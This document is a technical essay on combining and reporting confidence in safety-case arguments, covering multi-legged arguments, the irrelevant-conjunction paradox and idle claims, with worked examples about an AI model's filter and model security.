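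For one set of beliefs and 4,602 tests, testing alone and verification alone each leave a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together leave 0.045. Adding the second leg of the argument removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, though multiplying the two doubts would give a lower figure of 0.014. In other examples, the benefit of the second leg shrinks as faults in the oracle and faults in the specification become more closely associated. When the association is very strong, adding verification makes confidence slightly lower than it was with testing alone.

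Testing without failures can even lower confidence in the claim when the argument has only one leg. In one example, an expert is 99.6 per cent confident in the claim before seeing 17,921 tests without a failure, and 66.8 per cent confident afterwards. The expert initially expects that, if the specification is correct, the system will fail on about 0.04 per cent of demands. That rate is low enough for the claim to be true, but it would produce about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none would be very surprising if the oracle worked but certain if it didn't, so the result makes the expert doubt the oracle.

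The probability that the oracle is faulty therefore rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. The expert also believes that a faulty oracle usually goes with a faulty specification, and that a faulty specification means the system is unreliable, so confidence in the system falls. Given these beliefs, the clean result counts against the claim, because it is more than 100 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

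Adding a leg can do harm even when each leg would help on its own. Littlewood and Wright give this example:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Passing verification almost rules out an unreliable system built to a correct specification, because such a system would very probably have failed. It also casts doubt on the specification, because the expert thinks that a system built to a correct specification has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing, whereas any system passes against a faulty one. Without test results, the benefit of ruling out unreliable systems outweighs the added doubt. After 10,006 clean tests, such systems are already very improbable, so the verification mainly adds doubt. The probability of a faulty specification rises from 0.04 per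 cent to 3.7 per cent.

Littlewood and Wright attribute the loss mainly to the tests, which increase doubt about the oracle and so about the specification. This does happen, but in their own figures the clean tests raise the probability of a faulty specification only from 0.034 to 0.042 per cent. The verification accounts for almost all the rest.

In another example, 19,921 clean tests on their own raise confidence from 59.1 to 70.8 per cent. When the engineers add the same tests to a successful verification, confidence rises only from 67.018 to 67.025 per cent. How much a leg adds therefore depends on both the leg itself and what the engineers already know.

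Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold beliefs like these, and they suspect that some of the numbers are unrealistic. Their cautious assumptions probably exaggerate the effect, since a real faulty oracle would still catch some failures. Their searches found no case in which clean tests lowered confidence after a successful verification. They proved that this cannot happen in their model when the claim is that the system never fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass every test.

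If a developer expects a model to give at least a few harmful answers, but an automated grader finds none in thousands of attempts, the developer should check the grader before treating the result as strong evidence that the model is safe.

### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product rule and the sum of doubts for arguments in general. They withdrew this advice in December 2025 because both rules give very low figures for large arguments and barely reflect how an argument works. In their new method, an assessor chooses a rule for a step based on why it has several subclaims.

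One can picture all the ways the parent claim (the claim directly above the subclaims) could be false as an area, and each subclaim as covering part of it. These parts may be separate or overlap. The table shows the confidence in the parent claim that each rule gives for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
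| All necessary, with unknown dependence | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities | 0.761 |
| Each covers separate circumstances | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| All cover the same doubts, with complete overlap | Highest single confidence | 0.90 |
| All cover the same doubts independently | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

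(For subclaims that build on each other, Bloomfield and Rushby use conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95 for the later two. The average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.)

The same three figures for the subclaims can give support for the conclusion anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on how the subclaims relate. An assessor may therefore learn more by working out how they relate than by commissioning another test of one subclaim.

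A weighted average of confidence in the subclaims can overstate confidence in the parent claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard alone accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, another alone for 30 per cent, and all other cases for 10 per cent. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5 per cent. This is the right probability if exactly one of these situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. But many safety cases make the stronger claim that the system is safe in all the situations they cover. In this example, that claim can't be more probable than the least probable subclaim, at 80 per cent.

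Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts, 5 per cent and 10 per cent, leaves a doubt of 0.5 per cent, or 99.5 per cent confidence. The assessor then multiplies that confidence by confidence in the side-claim that justifies the step, which here is that the two methods are independent enough. If the assessor is only 90 per cent confident of this, the final figure is just under 90 per cent, which is lower than for testing alone.

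Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are independent seems too harsh, because testing would still give 95 per cent even if they overlapped completely. Weighing the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent. Multiplying makes sense when the whole step fails without the side-claim, but here only the extra confidence above 95 per cent depends on independence.

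For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. In an example with invented figures, a correct system passes its tests with a probability of 0.985 and an incorrect one with a probability of 0.331, partly because the oracle is poor. If engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test, these probabilities become 0.995 and 0.133, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from about 3 to about 7.5. Support for a claim about the specification therefore makes the same test result stronger evidence that the system is correct. Multiplying or averaging confidences would not capture this effect.

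### Objections to calculating confidence

All these rules produce precise numbers from personal judgments, and some engineers doubt that anyone should rely on the results. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published techniques for NASA. They found that proponents usually supported a technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce these examples, then varied them to look for implausible answers, and found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques.

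One counterexample concerns a system with a list of known hazards. With 85 per cent confidence that the list is complete, the technique gives 89.5 per cent confidence that the system is safe. Reducing that 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowers confidence in safety only to 86.4 per cent. Techniques that use averages also have problems. An average can obscure one very weak subclaim among nineteen strong ones, and it can depend on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent have an average of 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

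Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method requires assessors to judge an argument logically sound before calculating anything, so an assessor would already have rejected a subclaim that was almost certainly false, or a list of hazards that nobody believed was complete. Their rule for side-claims also responds more sensibly to less extreme changes. If confidence in the claims about the hazards is 90 per cent, raising confidence that the list is complete from 85 to 99.9 per cent raises confidence in safety from 76.5 to 89.9 per cent. They consider the splitting example contrived, because an argument over separate circumstances usually divides naturally.

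The reply deals well with the extreme cases, but less well with a subclaim that assessors accept with some unease. If one subclaim stands at 70 per cent and 19 others at 99 per cent, the average is still over 97 per cent, so an assessor would have to look at the separate figures to notice the weak one. Fixed weights solve the splitting problem, since ten pieces that share half the weight still contribute half of the total, but somebody has to justify the weights.

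Graydon and Holloway's broader objection is that a worked example can't show that a technique is trustworthy. They put the burden of proof on its proponents and ask for controlled experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with more worked examples rather than such a study. But they give the numbers a smaller role. Logical soundness and the search for defeaters remain the main tests of a safety case, while the calculations help engineers compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more effort is worthwhile. A rough figure may be good enough for those purposes. A developer who wanted to release a system because its calculated confidence had passed 95 per cent would still need the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

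*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) presents a non-numerical method in which an assessor marks each claim at the bottom of an argument as true, false or uncertain. The assessor can mark a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that judgement, or if they can reasonably treat the claim as an assumption that someone will control. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the claim above it becomes uncertain, whether its subclaims are true, false or uncertain.

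One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in images. Suppose tests show that the tool finds cracks as well as experts who look at the same images. Experts might still find more cracks by inspecting the real structure, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection remains uncertain, and further testing on the same images could not resolve this.

This makes it harder to overlook a doubt about one claim because of a strong result for another, but the three labels cannot show small doubts accumulating. If seven independent claims each had a 95 per cent probability of being true, they might all be labelled true. Their conjunction would then be labelled true as well, although multiplying the probabilities gives it only about a 70 per cent chance. The labels can also hide real support. If a test raised a claim's probability from 50 to 80 per cent but the assessor still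 considered the claim uncertain, its label would not change.

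## Why support for the whole need not reach every part

Support for one component of a safety case usually raises the probability of the conclusion. But even in very simple cases, a result can support the whole argument without supporting each of its components. Philosophers study this as the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking paradox.

### How one result could support everything

The problem first arose for the hypothetico-deductive account of evidence. On this account, evidence supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis and background knowledge together entail the evidence, and the background knowledge alone does not. *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction* (Fitelson, 2002) gives the example of Halley's comet, whose return in 1758 supported Newton's theory of gravitation. Coulomb's law, which describes the force between electric charges, has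 nothing to do with comets. But if Newton's theory entails the comet's return, then "Newton's theory and Coulomb's law" entails it too, so the return also supports the conjunction. The added claim can even be absurd, such as "the moon consists of green cheese", the example in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* (Sprenger, 2020).

Coulomb's law is here an irrelevant conjunct, a claim joined by "and" to a tested claim although the test has no bearing on it. Supporting a strange conjunction might seem harmless, but it leads to absurdity if support also passes to whatever a supported claim entails. Error Statistics' *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, a 2013 blog post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, sets out the argument. With H for the tested claim and X for the irrelevant one, it runs roughly as follows:

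1. If a result supports H, it also supports "H and X".
2. If a result supports a claim, it supports everything that the claim entails.
3. "H and X" entails X.
4. Therefore, if a result supports H, it supports X.

X could be any unrelated claim that is consistent with H, so a result that supported anything would support almost everything. For example, the comet's return would be evidence for claims about electric charges and cheese.

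Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting one of the first two premises. Carl Hempel proposed premise 2 in the 1940s as a condition that every account of evidence should meet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the special consequence condition. Hempel's own account keeps premise 2 and rejects premise 1. The hypothetico-deductive account does the opposite, and so do Bayesians, who say that a result supports a claim when it raises the claim's probability.

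A roll of a fair die shows why Bayesians reject premise 2. Learning that the number is even raises the probability that it is 6 from 1/6 to 1/3, but lowers the probability that it is 3, 5 or 6 from 1/2 to 1/3. The evidence therefore supports the first claim and counts against the second, even though the first entails the second.

Premise 2 probably seems plausible because probability follows a similar rule, that whatever a claim entails is at least as probable as the claim itself. Mayo quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who requires any measure of support to follow the same rule. A commenter on her post replies, rightly it seems, that Schervish means the level of support after the data, not the change in support. After the roll, "3, 5 or 6" is still at least as probable as "6", even though its probability has fallen.

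### A filter and a stolen model

Suppose a safety case for the AI assistant claims that its filter works (H) and that outsiders cannot steal the model (X). Before testing, H has a probability of 0.5, X has a probability of 0.8, and the two are independent. Testers then attack the filter and get no harmful help. The probability of this result is 0.9 if the filter works and 0.1 if it doesn't, whether or not outsiders can steal the model.

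| Possibility | Before | Chance of a clean result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter works, model secure | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Filter works, model not secure | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Filter broken, model secure | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Filter broken, model not secure | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The probability of H, which is the sum of the first two rows, rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The probability of "H and X" rises from 0.40 to 0.72. The probability of X, which is the sum of the first and third rows, is 0.80 both before and after the test. The developer could truthfully report that testing made it much more probable that the filter works and the model is secure, even though the test provided no evidence about the model's security.

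The second row shows that the conjunction's rise has little to do with X. The probability that the filter works and the model is *not* secure also rises, from 0.10 to 0.18, so a critic could cite the same test as support for that conjunction.

How much support the conjunction gets depends on the measure:

| Claim | Difference | Ratio of after to before | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.40 | 1.8 | 9 |
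| H and X | 0.32 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The likelihood ratio is lower for the conjunction because there are more ways for it to be false. One is that the filter works but the model isn't secure, in which case a clean result is as probable as when both claims are true. If the conjunction is false, there is a one-in-six chance that this is the case, so the probability of a clean result is 1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.1, or about 0.23. Dividing 0.9 by this figure gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.9.

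### How much less the conjunction gains

Many Bayesians accept that the test supports the conjunction of H and X, but reply that it supports the conjunction less than it supports H alone. The Bayesians John Earman and Roger Rosenkrantz defended this reply for results that H makes certain, using the difference measure. Fitelson objected that their proofs made no real use of the irrelevance of X, so they would apply just as well to an added claim closely connected with the test. His own proof assumed that X is independent of H, of the evidence E, and of H and E together.

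Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, found that a weaker condition is enough. Their theorem has three conditions:

- E supports H.
- P(E | H and X) = P(E | H), so that once H is given, adding X makes the result neither more nor less probable.
- P(X | H) is not 1, so that H does not already make X certain.

If these conditions hold and "H and X" is possible, E also supports "H and X". E supports the conjunction less than it supports H when support is measured by the difference between posterior and prior or by the likelihood ratio, and equally when it is measured by the ratio of posterior to prior.

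E is equally probable given H and given "H and X", so learning E multiplies the probability of each claim by the same number, P(E | H)/P(E). In the example this number is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the ratio measure gives both claims the same support. The conjunction starts from a lower probability, so the same multiplication adds less to it. The difference between its new and old probabilities is P(X | H) times the difference for H, which here is 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.32.

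A conjunct that is "irrelevant" under the second condition can still gain support from the test. Hawthorne and Fitelson illustrate the condition with a coin. H says that the coin is fair, E is heads on the first toss, and X is heads on the second. If the coin is fair, the tosses are independent, so the condition holds. Suppose the only alternative is a coin that always lands tails, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Heads on the first toss then proves that the coin is fair and raises the probability of heads on the second from 1/4 to 1/2. To show that a test gives no evidence about X, a safety engineer therefore has to check whether the result changes the probability of X. In the filter example it does not, because X is also independent of H.

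Philosophers disagree about whether the equal scores under the ratio measure are a fault. Fitelson treats them as a reason to reject the ratio. Peter Milne, who defends the ratio, called the traditional problem a "wretched shibboleth". Fitelson has some sympathy with this view when H entails the evidence.

### Is the intuition mistaken?

Patrick Maher thinks the usual Bayesian reply, that E supports "H and X" less than it supports H alone, concedes too much. In *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (Maher, 2004), he traces the problem to an intuition that if X is irrelevant to H and E, then E cannot support "H and X" at all. The usual reply works only for some measures of support, and it leaves this intuition in conflict with the theory. Maher instead says the intuition is false.

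His example is two tosses of a fair coin. The probability that both land heads is 1/4, and it rises to 1/2 after the first lands heads, even though the first toss has no influence on the second. So if support means a rise in probability, evidence about one conjunct can support a conjunction.

Some philosophers, including Nelson Goodman, seem to have used "confirm" in a stronger sense, in which evidence confirms a claim only if it raises the probability of every part of the claim. Maher doubts that ordinary usage requires this. He also points out that if it did, the Bayesian definition would fail more seriously, because Rudolf Carnap had shown that evidence can support a conjunction without supporting either conjunct.

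Two filters can illustrate Carnap's result. Suppose engineers believe that each filter has a 0.8 probability of working and that the two are independent, so the probability that both work is 0.64. The engineers then discover that both filters run the same software, which means either both work or neither does. The probability that both work rises to 0.8, while the probability for each filter stays at 0.8. The discovery supports the conjunction but neither of its parts, because it concerns only how the parts are related.

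Maher's argument is convincing about probability, but the word "supports" can still mislead readers in practice. A reader who sees "testing supports the claim that the filter works and the model is secure" will often take "supports" in the stronger sense and conclude that there is now some evidence that the model is secure.

### When a bad result looks milder

The usual reply is that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis reduces the support that a favorable result gives the whole. Crupi and Tentori (2010) noticed in *Irrelevant Conjunction* that this has an awkward consequence, since the added claim may also reduce how much an unfavorable result counts against the whole.

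Suppose the testers do get harmful help through the filter, and that this result has a probability of 0.1 if the filter works and 0.9 if it doesn't. H falls from 0.50 to 0.10, while "H and X" falls from 0.40 to 0.08. The likelihood ratio is 0.11 for H and 0.13 for the conjunction, which is closer to the neutral value of 1. The difference is −0.40 for H but only −0.32 for the conjunction. On both measures, adding a claim about security makes the bad result look less damaging to the developer's case.

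Crupi and Tentori present this as a conversation with a Dr Cheap, who has just received evidence against his hypothesis. He says the evidence counts less against the combination of his hypothesis and a second one, and even less if he adds a third. His colleague asks whether the extra hypotheses make the evidence less surprising, which they don't.

The table shows what happens to the filter claim as a developer adds more unrelated claims, each with a probability of 0.8 and independent of the rest.

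| Unrelated claims added | Before | After a clean result | Likelihood ratio | After a bad result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 3.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 2.1 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

With ten added claims, the bad result lowers the probability of the conjunction by only about four percentage points, compared with 40 for the filter claim alone. The likelihood ratio is harder to manipulate. The bad result always divides the probability of the conjunction by five, so the ratio for that result can never rise above 0.2, however many claims the developer adds. The clean result always multiplies that probability by 1.8, so its ratio can never fall below 1.8, and adding claims can't remove the support completely.

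Padding also makes the conjunction less probable both before and after the test, so it would not deceive a regulator who asked only how probable the padded claim now is, because 0.08 is lower than 0.10. It could mislead someone who asks how much damage the test did and receives an answer about the whole bundle. A developer could write that the failed filter test "had a limited effect on overall confidence", and this would be true largely because overall confidence was already low.

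Crupi and Tentori want a measure that gives an irrelevant conjunct no advantage. The conjunction should gain less than H from good evidence and lose at least as much as H from bad evidence. They examined eight measures, including the difference, the ratio and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, and proved that each meets exactly one of these requirements. They propose a measure called Z, which divides a rise in probability by the largest possible rise, and divides a fall by the largest possible fall and gives the result a minus sign.

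For the clean result, Z is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, for H and 0.32/0.60, or about 0.53, for the conjunction. For the bad result, Z is −0.40/0.50 for H and −0.32/0.40 for the conjunction, both of which equal −0.80. The measure appeared in the 1970s as the "certainty factor" in MYCIN, an early expert system.

Fitelson suggested that one could also respond to Crupi and Tentori by accepting that irrelevant conjuncts dilute evidence both for and against a hypothesis. Dr Cheap would then be right. Crupi and Tentori object that dilution fails when evidence refutes H outright. Such evidence also refutes "H and X", so a measure that gives every refuted claim its lowest score must score the two equally. This is a good objection to dilution as a universal rule, but a defender could limit the rule to evidence that falls short of refutation. The likelihood ratio already behaves this way, since it is zero for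 both claims if the result is impossible when the filter works.

Under every measure, the bad result counts against the filter claim and has no bearing on the security claim. The measures differ only in the score they give the claims taken together, so a safety case can be written before this dispute is settled.

### An untested claim inside a tested bundle

Mayo, following the philosopher Clark Glymour, thinks that changing the size of the support misses the real fault. In her example, observations of starlight bending near the sun support the general theory of relativity, which is then conjoined with the claim that the radioactivity of water released from the Fukushima nuclear plant is within acceptable limits. A Bayesian says that the observations support the conjunction but not the claim about the water. Mayo, paraphrasing Glymour, is not reassured by this. She raises the same objection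 to Z, because it still gives the conjunction a positive score.

Mayo objects that nobody has done anything to find out whether the conjunction is false because of the water. In the filter example, if the filter works but the model is not secure, the conjunction is false, but the testers still have a 0.9 chance of a clean result, the same as if the conjunction were true. Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test" for the conjunction, in line with her view in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it if it were false.

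A commenter on Mayo's Error Statistics post argued that if a result rules out one way a claim could be wrong, the claim is better supported than before. Mayo replied that the procedure invites errors instead of ruling them out, because someone can attach any claim to a successful test.

The clean result seems to remove most of the probability that the conjunction is false because of a broken filter, and a decision that depends on both claims should take this into account. But the result is a poor basis for saying that the conjunction has been tested. Lowering the score doesn't fix this, because the reader can't tell from a low score why it is low.

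Suppose a different set of tests covers both the filter and the model's security. It raises H from 0.50 to 0.80 and X from 0.80 to 0.90, and the two claims remain independent. The conjunction then rises from 0.40 to 0.72, as it did after the filter test. Its likelihood ratio is again 3.9, and any other measure that depends only on the conjunction's probabilities before and after the tests is also unchanged. Someone reading a safety case that reported only these figures could not tell modest evidence for both claims from strong evidence for one and none for the other.

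### Support that reaches the separate content

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed a stricter notion, "genuine confirmation", meant to distinguish such cases. The clearest example is an extreme one, in which someone attaches a claim X directly to the evidence. "I feel good" raises the probability of "I feel good and you feel bad", but only because it makes the first half certain. It does not support the second half, which goes beyond the evidence.

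Schurz therefore divides a claim into its smallest separate pieces of content and counts these pieces and their combinations as its parts. Evidence fully confirms a claim, in his sense, if it raises the probability of every part that goes beyond the evidence. It partially confirms a claim if it fully confirms at least one such part and lowers the probability of none. In the filter example, the parts of "H and X" are H, X and the conjunction itself. The clean result raises the probability of H and of the conjunction but leaves the probability of X unchanged. If H has no smaller parts, the result fully confirms H and only partially confirms "H and X".

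The definition has to limit what counts as a part, because every supported claim entails some other claim that the evidence counts against. For example, "the filter works" entails "the filter works or an attack will succeed". Before the test, this weaker claim has a probability of 0.95, because it is false only if the filter is broken and the testers still get a clean result. After a clean result, it is true only if the filter works, so its probability falls to 0.90. Schurz excludes such consequences because their second half could be replaced with any other claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and they would still follow from "the filter works".

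Engineers can often avoid this technical question because a safety case is already divided into claims. If it follows the rule of one claim per box, the boxes provide a reasonable list of parts.

Schurz also has a numerical version, which averages support over all the parts. With the difference measure, the parts of "H and X" score 0.40, 0 and 0.32 after the clean result. Their average is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for H alone. The conjunction also scores lower than H alone with the ratio measure. But averaging does not solve Crupi and Tentori's problem, because the average after the bad result is −0.24, milder than the −0.32 for the conjunction itself. A list of the parts' scores is more informative than their average.

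The strongest reason to care about the separate parts is Schurz's proof that if the evidence never supports one part of a claim, the whole claim can never become more probable than that part. The probability of the security claim stays at 0.8, so the probability of the conjunction cannot exceed 0.8, however many times the testers attack the filter. The figures below assume that each clean result is independent given the state of the filter.

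| Clean results | Filter works | Filter works and model secure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.799 |

Only evidence about security could raise the joint probability of the two claims above 0.8. But the first result looks like excellent progress towards establishing both, so a developer who extrapolated from it might plan another year of filter tests.

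An unsupported part of a hypothesis may be harder to spot when it isn't a separate claim joined on with "and". Schurz's example is the hypothesis that God wants an economic recession and that whatever God wants happens. This entails a recession, so observing one raises the hypothesis's probability. But the general idea behind it, that there is something God wants and it happens, would have fitted any other economic outcome equally well, so the recession doesn't support it. A developer might similarly explain an assistant's refusals by saying it has a deep commitment to protecting people and always acts on its commitments. If the assistant had complied, someone could have explained that by a deep commitment to obedience. The general idea that commitments govern its behaviour would gain support only if the explanation predicted further results that weren't used to construct it.

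Maher denies that evidence must support every part of a claim to "confirm" it. That requirement would exclude the support in the two-filter example, where learning that the filters share software raises the probability that both work from 0.64 to 0.80. A release decision that needs both filters to work should take this increase into account. The requirement is more useful for checking what a test report implies about the individual claims.

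### Reporting each component separately

Safety case authors should report how much a result supports each component, not only how much it supports a bundle of them. For the clean filter test, they would report that the probability that the filter works rose from 0.50 to 0.90, while the probability that the model is secure stayed at 0.80. If they prefer grades to numbers, they can write "strong support" beside the filter claim and "no bearing" beside the security claim. After a failed test, reporting on each component also prevents them from hiding a large loss of support for one component behind a smaller loss for the whole.

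A report that gives figures for the components still needs one for the conjunction. Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that evidence can support two claims separately without supporting them together. Suppose two independent filters each have a 0.4 probability of working, so the probability that both work is 0.16. A monitor then shows that exactly one works, but not which. The probability for each filter rises to 0.5, while the probability that both work falls to zero. A report that listed only the components would show two improvements, even though an argument that needed both filters would have failed.

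According to Koscholke, if evidence supports each of two claims and also supports the claim that both are false, it must support their conjunction. This is because the probability that both claims are true equals the sum of their separate probabilities, minus 1, plus the probability that both are false. If all three rise, the probability of the conjunction must rise too. In the monitor example, the probability that both filters are broken fell from 0.36 to zero, which more than cancelled the combined rise in the two separate probabilities. An author who finds that a result favours each of two components can therefore check how the result changes the probability that both are false before claiming that it favours the pair.

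## Claims that the conclusion does not need

An idle component is a claim that can be removed from a safety case without changing the support for the top claim. Such a claim may still be well tested, so reporting how far a test supports each component does not show whether the top claim depends on that component.

### The deletion test

A reviewer can check whether a component is idle by removing it from the argument, along with any evidence and lower claims that support nothing else, and seeing whether the case for the top claim gets weaker. The reviewer starts with the authors' confidence in each claim. After removing a claim, the reviewer returns to what they would have believed about its subject without the safety case. Removing a claim is therefore different from denying it or switching off the safeguard it describes. A reviewer who removes "the filter works" loses the authors' reasons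 for believing that it works, but gains no reason to think it is broken.

Suppose the top claim of a safety case for an AI assistant is true only if the assistant's filter works and outsiders cannot steal the model. The safety case gives each of these two claims a probability of 90 per cent and treats them as independent, so the top claim is 81 per cent probable. If a reviewer removes the security claim, and would have thought it 50 per cent probable without the safety case, the top claim falls to 45 per cent. The safety case also includes a claim, held with 90 per cent confidence, that an advisory board met every month. Removing only this claim leaves the top claim at 81 per cent if the meetings have no bearing on the filter or the model's security.

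A calculation that ignores what the claims mean would give different answers. Multiplying all three confidences gives 73 per cent, so the claim about the board seems to lower confidence in the conclusion. Drawing the board's meetings as a separate leg and applying the rule for independent legs would give 98 per cent, so the same claim would seem to raise confidence greatly. Graydon warns of this second error in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. An author can write a rule that draws a conclusion from an irrelevant premise, and a mechanical assessment of confidence will then be too high.

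John Rushby has suggested a version of the deletion test in which an evaluator temporarily removes an assumption and uses proof-checking software to see how the proof fails. Graydon objects that Rushby does not explain how to judge evidence when an error is likely to be a matter of degree. The test can also make an unnecessary claim look essential. One of Graydon's examples is a rule that a program meets its deadlines if engineers have reviewed the code and it has passed unit tests, which check its parts separately. Removing the claim about the review would make the proof fail, even if the reviewers never looked at timing. A person still has to judge whether the claim is a reason to believe the conclusion.

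A reader can check whether the conclusion needs a component by asking which doubt about the conclusion would return if the component were removed. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes "eliminative" arguments, in which removing specific doubts increases confidence. If a claim removes no doubt about the conclusion, the conclusion does not need it.

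### How a claim can be idle

Some premises do not support the conclusion they are offered for. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found an example in the safety case for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. The safety case gave four premises for the claim that there was enough direct evidence of the validity of the flight crew training design, but only one was relevant. The other three were that various aspects of the training had a specification, which could also be true of a badly designed course.

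The conclusion also does not need a claim that another component already entails. If a safety case claims that a filter stops harmful requests in every language, a further claim that it stops them in English adds nothing. Tests in English may still be evidence for the broader claim, so a reviewer who removes the narrower claim should move its test results to the broader one.

One leg of a safety argument can be unnecessary because it shares an assumption with a stronger leg. Engineers might prove that a train's braking software meets its specification, then add a leg based on tests that compare the software with the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both legs fail. If it is right, a sound proof is enough to support the conclusion, so the tests help only if the proof might contain a mistake.

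Other claims are true but only make the safety case look thorough. For example, "The safety team held forty meetings" doesn't show what the team found or changed.

### Good evidence for a claim of little use

A claim that the conclusion does not need can still have excellent evidence. Goodenough separates the trustworthiness of evidence from its relevance, which is how far the conclusion follows from it. In his example, static analysis of a program finds no coding errors. The engineers can check that the tool is powerful enough, that they used it correctly on all the code, and that nobody dismissed a real error as a false alarm. Even if they remove all these doubts, the result is only weak evidence that the system is reliable, defined here as failing on fewer than one in a thousand demands. This is because the analysis cannot detect problems such as mistakes in the requirements and many timing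 faults.

The analysis gives the top claim some support here, because coding errors are one way for a system to be unreliable. If another component had already ruled them out, the same analysis would not support the top claim any further. Repeating it with a better tool would then strengthen the evidence for the claim about coding errors, but not for the top claim.

### Load-bearing claims with no evidence

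A component is load-bearing if the top claim would not be adequately supported without it. A load-bearing component with no evidence behind it can look much like an idle one, because in both cases no test result strengthens the conclusion through that component. The deletion test distinguishes them by checking whether the top claim is still adequately supported when the component is removed.

Suppose the assistant's safety case includes, without support, the claim that nobody can steal the model. Its top claim then gets a probability of 90 per cent, the same as the claim about the filter. When the reviewer strikes the security claim and falls back on 50 per cent for the model's security, the top claim drops to 45 per cent. For this reviewer it was only 45 per cent probable all along, because a bare assertion gave no reason to move from 50 per cent. Striking the security claim therefore shows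 that the argument never established its conclusion, whereas striking the claim about the advisory board leaves the top claim's probability unchanged.

Greenwell and colleagues found an unsupported claim in the Opalinus Clay safety case, which argues that a clay formation in Switzerland is stable enough to store radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years. The safety case states that uncertainties were treated pessimistically or conservatively, but it gives no evidence of this. If they were treated optimistically, the calculated risks could be too low, so the conclusion probably depends on the claim.

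A claim that the conclusion needs can legitimately have no evidence if it is an explicit assumption. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, accept an assumption if it is clearly identified and all stakeholders agree to it. The Opalinus Clay argument assumed that future people who disturbed the site would have roughly present-day technology. Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to imagine how anyone could avoid this assumption, although future inventions could make the analysis irrelevant.

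The deletion test cannot find a claim that the conclusion needs but nobody wrote down. A preliminary safety case for the whole of European airspace included a region-by-region argument that did not consider aircraft handovers between controllers in neighbouring regions. The case contained no claim about handovers for a reviewer to delete. Bloomfield and Rushby try to expose such gaps by requiring subclaims to guarantee the claim above them. They argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" it, the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The chart does not show how the evidence supports that claim, so reviewers cannot challenge the connection.

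It isn't always obvious whether a claim should be deleted because the conclusion doesn't need it, or kept and supported with more evidence. Holloway and Wasson call a premise relevant if believing it makes the conclusion at least slightly more believable. In one of their exercises, the premise that California has a larger area than New York is irrelevant to the claim that it has more inhabitants, unless the author adds an argument connecting area with population. Similarly, a reviewer could delete the premises about flight crew training, or the authors could try to show that their way of specifying a course tends to produce valid courses. Greenwell and colleagues noticed that an existing classification of fallacies had this problem, since it could count the same step as both irrelevant and insufficiently supported.

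### When either leg would be enough

A safety case may need at least one of two legs without needing either one in particular. Two independent legs might each give 99 per cent confidence in the top claim, when 99 per cent is enough for release. Together they give 99.99 per cent. Removing either leg leaves 99 per cent, which is still enough, but removing both leaves the reviewer with whatever they believed before reading the safety case.

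Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it also complicates judgments about causes. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, the absence of just one fire would not have saved the house. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither fire had anything to do with the damage.

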